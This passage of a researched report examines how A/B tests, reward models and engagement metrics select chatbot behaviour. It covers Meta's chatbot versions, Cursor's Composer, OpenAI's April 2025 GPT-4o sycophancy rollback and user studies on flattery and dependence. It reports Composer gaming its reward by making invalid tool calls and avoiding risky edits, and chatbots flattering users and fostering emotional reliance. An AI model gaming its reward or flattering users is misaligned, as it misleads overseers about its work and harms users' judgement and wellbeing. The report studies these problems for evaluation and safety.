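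The table gives the results for the eight released versions. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero. The last two columns give the *win rate*, the percentage of prompts for which a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the previous version's, so 50% is a tie. "User" prompts came from the public, and "internal" prompts came from people testing the model for Meta.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user | Win rate, internal |
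|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73%* | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions gained on both breadth and depth, although they summarise the result as seven. Breadth rose for every version except V8, and depth rose for every version except V12. Only four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) gained on both with both intervals entirely above zero.

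Some of the gains came largely from pictures rather than conversation. V9 introduced pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7% increase in breadth over a text-only model, about as much as V9 gained in total. V10 began offering pictures unprompted, which they call the main driver of that version's engagement.

If each version was tested against its immediate predecessor, the eight depth results compound to a 74% rise. That is probably too high, partly because tests tend to overstate the gains of winning candidates. It is also unclear which model V13 was tested against, because the paper sometimes says the previous version and sometimes the model in production. If it was the failed V12, part of V13's 19.4% gain only made up for what V12 had lost.

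### The failure of version 12

The reward model scored V12's answers above V11's on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest figure for any version. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards answers that the reward model scored highly, including kinds of answer for which the reward model had little evidence. The win rate of only 43.7% on internal prompts was an early hint of this. V12 had apparently learned to score higher with the reward model on one kind of prompt without becoming more enjoyable to talk to.

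The reward models were also weaker than a 70% win rate might suggest. One trained on annotators' choices up to mid-October 2024 agreed with annotators on only 51% of pairs in the next month's batch of interactive chats, which is close to chance. Adding that batch to the training data raised agreement on it to 63%, but this helps little in judging the next model.

The team then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between results on user and internal prompts should count as a warning. Treating a high score as suspicious is unusual, but it is sensible when the score comes from a model whose ratings were used as a training target.

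There is little evidence for a limit of 65% in particular. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 kept to it, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the largest gain in breadth of all. V11, which also succeeded, had a win rate of 66.5%. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of prompt distinguishes V12 much more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 7 for every other version. But V12 was the only failure among the eight versions, so any rule drawn from it is a guess about later versions.

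The V12 case is also a reason to run live tests. An offline measure that had looked reliable for several versions gave a misleading result for V12, and without the A/B test the team might have considered the version its greatest success.

### What else changed at Meta

The team tracked many traits besides engagement, though it didn't measure all of them for every version. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8, the last version with a published figure. Most of this rise came before the public launch, so live tests on the public can't have caused that part. On user prompts, the share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15.

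Nie and colleagues' table of results doesn't support their account of emoji use. They write that emoji use changed by 238.5%, with peaks in V11 and V12, and that they corrected the excess in later versions. In the table, the share of answers containing emojis falls from 27.8% in V1 to 16.7% in V12, the last version with a figure. The 238.5% figure matches the rise in the share of answers containing lists, from 3.9% in V2 to 13.2% in V15. V12 may have used more emojis per answer, but the published numbers don't show whether it did.

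A separate experiment shows how such habits can grow without being rewarded. The team removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that emojis could not raise or lower its scores. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The conversations used as prompts contained emojis from earlier turns, and the model copied and amplified them.

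Scores on standard benchmarks mostly held up. Between V8 and V14, general knowledge on the MMLU test rose from 83.2% to 84.5%, and mathematics on the MATH test from 55.4% to 58.7%. Programming on the MBPP test fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, far below the 86.0% scored by the Llama model the team started from. That loss may be acceptable in a product where few people want code, but a criterion based only on breadth and depth would not have revealed it.

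None of the metrics listed in the paper measures sycophancy or users' wellbeing. The nearest are positive tone, cooperativeness and the absence of preaching, and a flattering model would probably do well on all of them. The team knew about the risk, and mentions ChatGPT's sycophancy when explaining why ratings at the end of a conversation are poor training data. Partly for this reason, it used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose training examples, not in the reward for reinforcement learning. It also required each model to pass automated safety checks and red teaming before release. But a model that became more engaging by agreeing with everybody would still have looked like an improvement in the published figures.

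### Coding assistants

Coding assistants offer better evidence of whether an answer was good, because developers can see whether programmers keep the code. GitHub's Copilot assistant has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, and GitHub trains dozens of candidate models for it each month. It runs them on fixed test cases, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their daily work, and puts the most promising through A/B tests. In those tests, GitHub measures how often programmers accept or hide a suggestion and how long it takes to appear.

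A programmer can accept a code suggestion with one keystroke and delete it a minute later, so counting only the code that stays is a stricter measure than the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

The coding tool Cursor uses a similar measure for its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test in which the improved model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. It gives no group sizes or confidence intervals. The improved model was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

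Cursor also trains Composer on these reactions, and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. During this training, Composer learned to score well without doing better work. The training software at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the share of responses with edits had fallen, and changed the reward.

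A developer that only selects among candidate models can run into the same problem. If the criterion is the share of edits that survive, a model that attempts only easy edits will score higher than one that attempts harder ones too and gets more work done. Engagement depth has the same flaw, because its average improves when difficult cases drop out. GitHub counts retained characters, which is harder to increase by doing less, although it could reward long-winded code.

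### The case that A/B tests select for retention

The researcher Daniel Paleka argues that A/B tests will gradually make chatbots better at keeping users, whether or not anyone intends it. Companies update their chatbots constantly, and any update can change behaviour in unintended ways. If a company releases only updates that hold or raise retention, the accidental changes it releases will tend to be ones that keep people coming back. Paleka compares this to evolution by mutation and selection, and to a crude form of reinforcement learning in which each update gets a reward of one or zero.

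Helping people more is one way to retain them, but it's difficult, and Paleka lists easier ones. A chatbot could agree with its users, encourage emotional attachment, or add a suggested follow-up to a complete answer. It could also avoid admitting it doesn't know something, in case the user tries a competitor, or recommend a paid upgrade when another company offers the same feature for free.

His evidence that companies select on retention is largely circumstantial: general practice in the software industry, the link between retention and revenue, and OpenAI's purchase in September 2025 of Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. The accounts from Meta and Chai are more direct, since both companies optimised their social chatbots for engagement and said so. They are weaker evidence about general assistants or coding tools, where developers also measure satisfaction and completed work. Satisfaction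 metrics don't always prevent flattery, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users but did well in its A/B test.

Paleka concedes that the pressure is weak, because each decision provides only about one bit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of eight equally promising candidates provides three bits, because it takes three such questions to single out one of eight. If seven of eight updates pass, as a team with good offline tests might expect, each decision provides only about half a bit. A few bits a month are too little information to produce an elaborate strategy for holding people's attention. Paleka therefore doubted in late 2025 that A/B tests had yet affected models' behavior much, though he expected their influence to grow.

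The concession is right about the final decision, but much of the selection happens earlier. At Meta, Li and colleagues built a predictor of engagement to decide which checkpoints and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to A/B test. Their method scores each candidate's answers to 4,832 fixed prompts and combines the result with three other features known before the test, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher capability tier than the current model. In the latest eight experiments, it never predicted a gain where the test found a loss, or the reverse, while using the answer scores alone led to that mistake 31 times.

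Most of this improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Within a tier, the full method was barely better than the simple score, at 66.7 against 63.0 on a measure that accounts for both missed effects and false alarms. The full method still agreed with the live results often enough to be useful, and it lets a team screen far more candidates for engagement than the team could test on users.

A/B tests also select training methods. Nie and colleagues used one to compare reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations with learning on older prompts. The fresh prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Another test favoured a new training algorithm, which raised breadth by 1.52%. Each result still provides only about one bit of information, but developers can use the winning method to train every later version, and that training puts far more pressure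 on the models than any launch decision does.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a single decision matters. A single approval would have released the candidate that kept saying goodbye to Meta AI's users. Having only a few bits limits how precisely selection can shape a model, but a developer can still approve a change that makes the model much worse.

Paleka proposes testing directly for behaviour that keeps users without helping them. He thinks existing tests for manipulative design measure this poorly. With such a test as a guardrail, a developer could still use retention to choose among candidate models, but would reject any that gained it through flattery or needless follow-up questions. Meta's team already tracked about a dozen traits of its chatbots' answers for each new version, so adding sycophancy would probably have taken little extra work.

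## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the second, dated 2 May, is much more detailed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is the fullest outside account. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

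### How OpenAI chose HH

For the April update, engineers made many new versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI took the handful that scored highest on its intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them on some of its users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

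By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial when the company began doing so in early 2023.

Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, then did a hands-on review of HH. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released HH anyway, citing positive signals from users who had tried it.

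OpenAI describes this as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it. But a handful of candidates had reached the A/B test, so the company could presumably have released one of the others. Neither account includes their scores or indicates whether they flattered people as much as HH did. If one of them had done nearly as well as HH with users and felt normal to the testers, OpenAI would have lost very little by choosing it.

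### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Altman's post is in some tension with that explanation, although it was one line on social media and much less than a release note.

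Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and Altman said paying users would follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

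Users in the A/B test liked a model that drew a lot of public scorn, which is a little puzzling. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints began almost immediately, so they cannot be mainly due to people slowly tiring of flattery they enjoyed at first, though that may well happen.

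A more likely reason is that an A/B test compares averages. HH could have won the test by slightly pleasing most users, even if it badly irritated 5% of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 5% would be 25 million people, more than enough to fill social media with complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the users who hated the update were OpenAI's most vocal, which fits this explanation, though no published breakdown of the test confirms it.

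### What went wrong in training

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

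An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause this together. Suppose the training software scores each answer by adding the primary signal to w times a new signal, where w is the new signal's weight. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the new one. A flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall if

0.7 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w,

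which is true when w is greater than 0.25. If the team adds one such signal with a weight of 0.15, the frank answer still wins, by 0.875 to 0.835. If it then adds a second signal with the same lean and the same weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.95. Reinforcement learning will now push the model towards flattery, although a test of either signal alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and changes to memory or data need not involve reward signals at all, so the real interaction was probably messier.

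OpenAI's staff also offered explanations, some of which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH after the rollback concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

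Jang's explanation and the newspaper's both fit OpenAI's official one. McLaughlin's can account for only part of the problem. Changing the system prompt did help, but OpenAI probably would not have replaced the whole model a day later if the prompt had been the main cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's answers than post-training.

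The thumbs signal probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI introduced it with the April update, but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Something else was apparently making GPT-4o more sycophantic before the April update. It could have been another part of its training or the company's habit of picking versions that users liked, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

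### What went wrong in selection

Training produced a flattering candidate, HH, and OpenAI's selection process failed to reject it. Correcting the reward weights would address only the training problem. If OpenAI kept the same selection criterion, a model that flattered people for a different reason could win the next A/B test. A good sycophancy test that candidates had to pass could have stopped HH even if nobody knew why it flattered people.

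OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not measure whether candidate models followed them. It was researching related issues, such as mirroring (imitating the user) and emotional reliance, but had not yet made this research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could therefore use intelligence and safety scores to narrow the candidates to a handful and still be left with sycophantic ones.

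The A/B test was poorly suited to catching what those tests had missed. OpenAI's live tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and HH's training had rewarded answers that did well on such ratings, so the test partly measured what OpenAI had trained HH to do. OpenAI has not said that it also trained HH to make users return daily, but flattery could raise that measure too.

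The remaining check was the hands-on testers, whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval. Their disagreement with the A/B test should therefore have counted for more than one bad result among many good ones. OpenAI now says much the same, and says the testers had noticed something its other measures missed.

How much weight the testers' misgivings deserved also depends on how often they objected to sound updates. Suppose 10% of updates are seriously flawed and the testers object to 80% of those. If they also object to 10% of sound updates, an objection raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 47%, and releasing the model anyway is reckless. If they object to half of all sound updates, an objection raises it only to 15%. OpenAI has not published its testers' track record, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time. Keeping such a record would be worthwhile,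 since the company now wants to give these impressions more weight.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before the launch decision but don't say when it was created.

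The newspaper's version is more convincing on this point. It has three sources, and the faults that the team member described, over-the-top validation and an eagerness to keep people talking, are a fair definition of sycophancy. OpenAI also admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The difference between the two versions affects what needed fixing. A new test would largely solve the problem if nobody had identified it, but if the Model Behavior team had identified it and the company still preferred its metrics, a new test helps only if the people in charge let a bad result stop a release.

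OpenAI's account and the newspaper's also differ on engagement. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it measures in A/B tests, but explains the launch by saying that users seemed to like the model. Only the newspaper reports that users returned daily at a higher rate. Without that detail, the episode looks like a mistake about satisfaction ratings alone.

### Why the rollback was only partial

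OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March 2025, almost certainly on 27 March. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the update's improvements as more intuitive conversation, more accurate instruction-following and smoother coding. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that it had just reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5.

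GG was also one of the versions that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back to an earlier version. OpenAI could restore an older model's manner only by also restoring its weaker coding, and separating the two would have taken more training.

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version, GG, with more balanced behaviour, which was presumably true compared with HH. According to the GPT-5 system card, the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in production, so it tried to limit the remaining sycophancy. But the standard for the rollback seems to have been only that the model be better than HH, and GG could meet that while still flattering people more than OpenAI wanted.

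GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not link the cases to particular versions, so it is unclear how many an older model would have avoided. Still, the cases suggest that OpenAI was weighing the gains in coding against something more serious than an annoying tone.

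### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI announced a long list of changes after the rollback. Later system cards and release notes make it possible to check some of them.

| Promise | Public record up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Carried out for GPT-5 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Blocking tests exist for misaligned behaviour; unclear for personality |
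| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders cannot check |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | No clear example |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Carried out in part |
| Test more of the behaviour that the Model Spec describes | Carried out in part |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Announcements, but not always limitations |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Carried out by autumn 2025 |

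The clearest change is the sycophancy test for GPT-5, in which OpenAI ran candidate models on fixed conversations that resembled real use and scored how sycophantic their answers were. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where a lower score means less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of GPT-5's answers was 69% lower than in GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

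OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the fixed test may overstate the improvement. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, although a grader that misses some kinds of flattery in the test would miss them there too. These figures also don't show how much the April rollback achieved, because they compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o rather than with HH.

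OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for emotional reliance. It acknowledged in May 2025 that its research on the subject was not yet part of its launch process, and the tests still did not exist when it launched GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, gives the August model's results on the later tests. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 50.7% of the August model's answers complied with the company's policies. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, 27.3% did. An updated model released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

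OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The low August scores therefore exaggerate how often the model failed in ordinary use, and part of the later gain is to be expected. But the August model had seemed much less sycophantic than its predecessor while doing badly on a closely related problem that nobody had yet tested for.

OpenAI has also changed what it looks for in live tests. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users pressure the model over long conversations. The new model did slightly worse than the previous one on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI then reviewed safety during its live tests, saw no increase in undesirable answers, released the model, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

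This decision resembles the release of HH in that OpenAI had a hint of trouble from one source and reassuring results from users. But in 2026 the company checked the live answers for specific faults, whereas in April 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model and came back to it. A live test can help detect sycophancy or emotional reliance if somebody examines the answers.

The promise to let behaviour block a launch is harder to assess, because the public would probably never hear about it if OpenAI blocked a candidate for its personality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. This is stricter than the 2025 promise in one respect, since it applies before wide internal use as well as public release. But OpenAI introduced the check along with other controls on a model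 with dangerous hacking skills, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a popular chatbot for being too flattering.

OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so it could launch a model without one and not break that promise. It has done better at announcing updates, but its record is still incomplete. On 22 January 2026, its *Model Release Notes* reported a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt that made the model's default personality more conversational. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced another update that gave the same model a more measured and grounded tone. It had once thought such modest changes in tone too subtle to announce. The January entry describes the intended improvement but mentions no known limitations, which OpenAI had said it would include.

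TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still complain that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. A handful of complaints and five tests are weak evidence about a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

### The Code Orange memo

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all of OpenAI's employees, writing that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

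Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, also mentions the code orange and explains that OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red for increasing levels of urgency.

The memo shows that the number of daily users was an explicit company goal six months after HH had won its A/B test partly on daily return. It does not prove that OpenAI chose its later models by daily use, because the company could also pursue the target through new features or by attracting new customers. A 5% rise would be large for a new model alone. Only one of the eight released versions of Meta's character chatbots raised engagement breadth by more than that.

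OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company looks at whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH is a counterexample, since people returned to it more often and OpenAI still concluded within days that releasing it had been a mistake.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". His memo called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Tangermann takes this to mean that the company would pursue engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic. The words he quotes don't establish this, because better use of ratings could include correcting for their bias towards agreeable answers.

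By then OpenAI at least had the sycophancy and emotional-reliance tests that it had lacked in April. It could pursue more daily users and still reject flattering models if it set a pass mark on those tests and applied it even to models that would attract more users. The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores but no such pass mark.

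## Whether users' approval tracks their interests

A developer that selects models by ratings and return visits assumes that people like and return to the models that serve them best. This is often true, because users can check many answers, for example by running code or confirming that a train exists. The assumption is weaker when someone asks whether to apologise to a sister, because pleasant advice and good advice can feel the same at the time.

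### The case for choosing by approval

Users know what they wanted from a conversation, which a developer usually doesn't, and they can stop using the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) relies on both points. The company writes that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also makes the "healthy engagement" argument for counting return visits, and says its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe.

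Developers who stop treating time spent as a goal remove the crudest incentive to serve users badly, since a model can lengthen a conversation just by being unclear. Whether users did what they came to do is a better criterion than whether they returned, but it is much harder to measure.

The main alternative to users' judgement is the judgement of staff and outside experts, but they are few in number, differ from most users and are sometimes badly wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 249 researchers whether talking to a sycophantic chatbot would push people further towards choices they already favoured. About 82% expected that it would, but it pushed people away from those choices.

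In the experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a right answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this happened because even a biased adviser mentions things people had overlooked.

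They also tested a version with instructions to be more sycophantic. It narrowed the gap much less than the ordinary version did, and users rated it slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. A developer choosing between the two by approval would have picked the one that narrowed the gap more.

The margin was tiny, though, and one result points the other way. The more sycophantic version left people more confident in their choices, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less. A developer choosing between the versions by users' confidence would therefore have picked the worse one.

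### Flattery and judgement

The case against using approval to choose models depends on three claims: people sometimes like answers that are bad for them, some candidate models give such answers more often than others, and developers can't tell which models do so from users' ratings or return visits.

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined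 to use it again.

This comparison can't show which of the two chatbots influenced people, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measures the difference between the effects of support and of harsh condemnation. The researchers considered neutral answers, but found that people often read them as approval.

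Also, no one knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so a participant who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The other two experiments largely avoid this problem. Their 1,605 participants imagined themselves in disputes where an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong. Compared with those who read a critical answer, those who read a supportive one were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other, but they rated the answer more highly.

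In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' comparison lacked. They made four versions of one OpenAI model: an ordinary version, one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

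Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. The accurate version did better only on the benchmark, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably.

Each study had about 50 people per version, so the margin of error on a comparison is around 0.4 standard deviations. Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery that an A/B test on a large service would detect.

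The three papers seem to disagree mostly because they compare different things. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot about as supportive as commercial ones to a much harsher one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering one. Naveed and Fain found that making a chatbot agree less lowered people's approval of it, but making it agree more did not raise their approval. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to about the level of agreement that users like best.

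If that is right, developers who choose models by user approval won't make them ever more flattering, but they will keep rejecting candidates that flatter less than users are used to, even when those candidates are more accurate. HH, the GPT-4o version that won its A/B test in April 2025, doesn't fit this well because it flattered people more than the model it replaced, though users may have preferred it for other reasons.

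### Liking a model less and wanting it more

A single conversation can't show how people's feelings about a model change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions act warm and seek a relationship with the user, and others act cool and formal, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. They assigned the versions at random, so the differences described below were caused by the versions.

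| Measure | Warm versions minus cool versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | about +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | about +4 |
| How helpful, whole month (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

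The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank by about 0.36 points per session. A one-week test would have measured an average lead of around 10 points, more than twice the lead at the end of the month. A longer test would correct this overestimate, but it might not help a developer that judges models by return visits, because participants' wish for AI companionship grew while their enjoyment faded. The trial can't show whether they would have returned by choice, because they had to talk to the model every weekday.

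Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to like the model less while growing sadder at each parting, which they treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cool one, about one more person showed this pattern. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. This pattern in questionnaire answers falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction, but a developer that judged a model by how often users return would count this kind of harm as success.

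Warmth gave models no advantage when people were asked whether a model was helpful, so developers can avoid some of the problem by asking that question, but not all of it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people still preferred the supportive answers when they rated quality.

The second claim, that models differ in these traits, is easy to support. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate warmth that participants liked best. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. Both results can be correct, because warmth and sycophancy are different traits. The rise in warmth is consistent with companies selecting for approval, but they could also have made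 their models warmer on purpose.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavy use directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

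People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but people whose month went badly may have used the chatbot more as a result.

The comparisons between voice and text are closer to causal evidence. At equal amounts of use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voices also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text), and holding time equal removes any effect the voices had by prolonging use. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness during the month could have been seasonal.

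OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the companion study, which was entirely correlational. OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed about 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group had many of them. OpenAI and MIT warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

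### Harm to a small group

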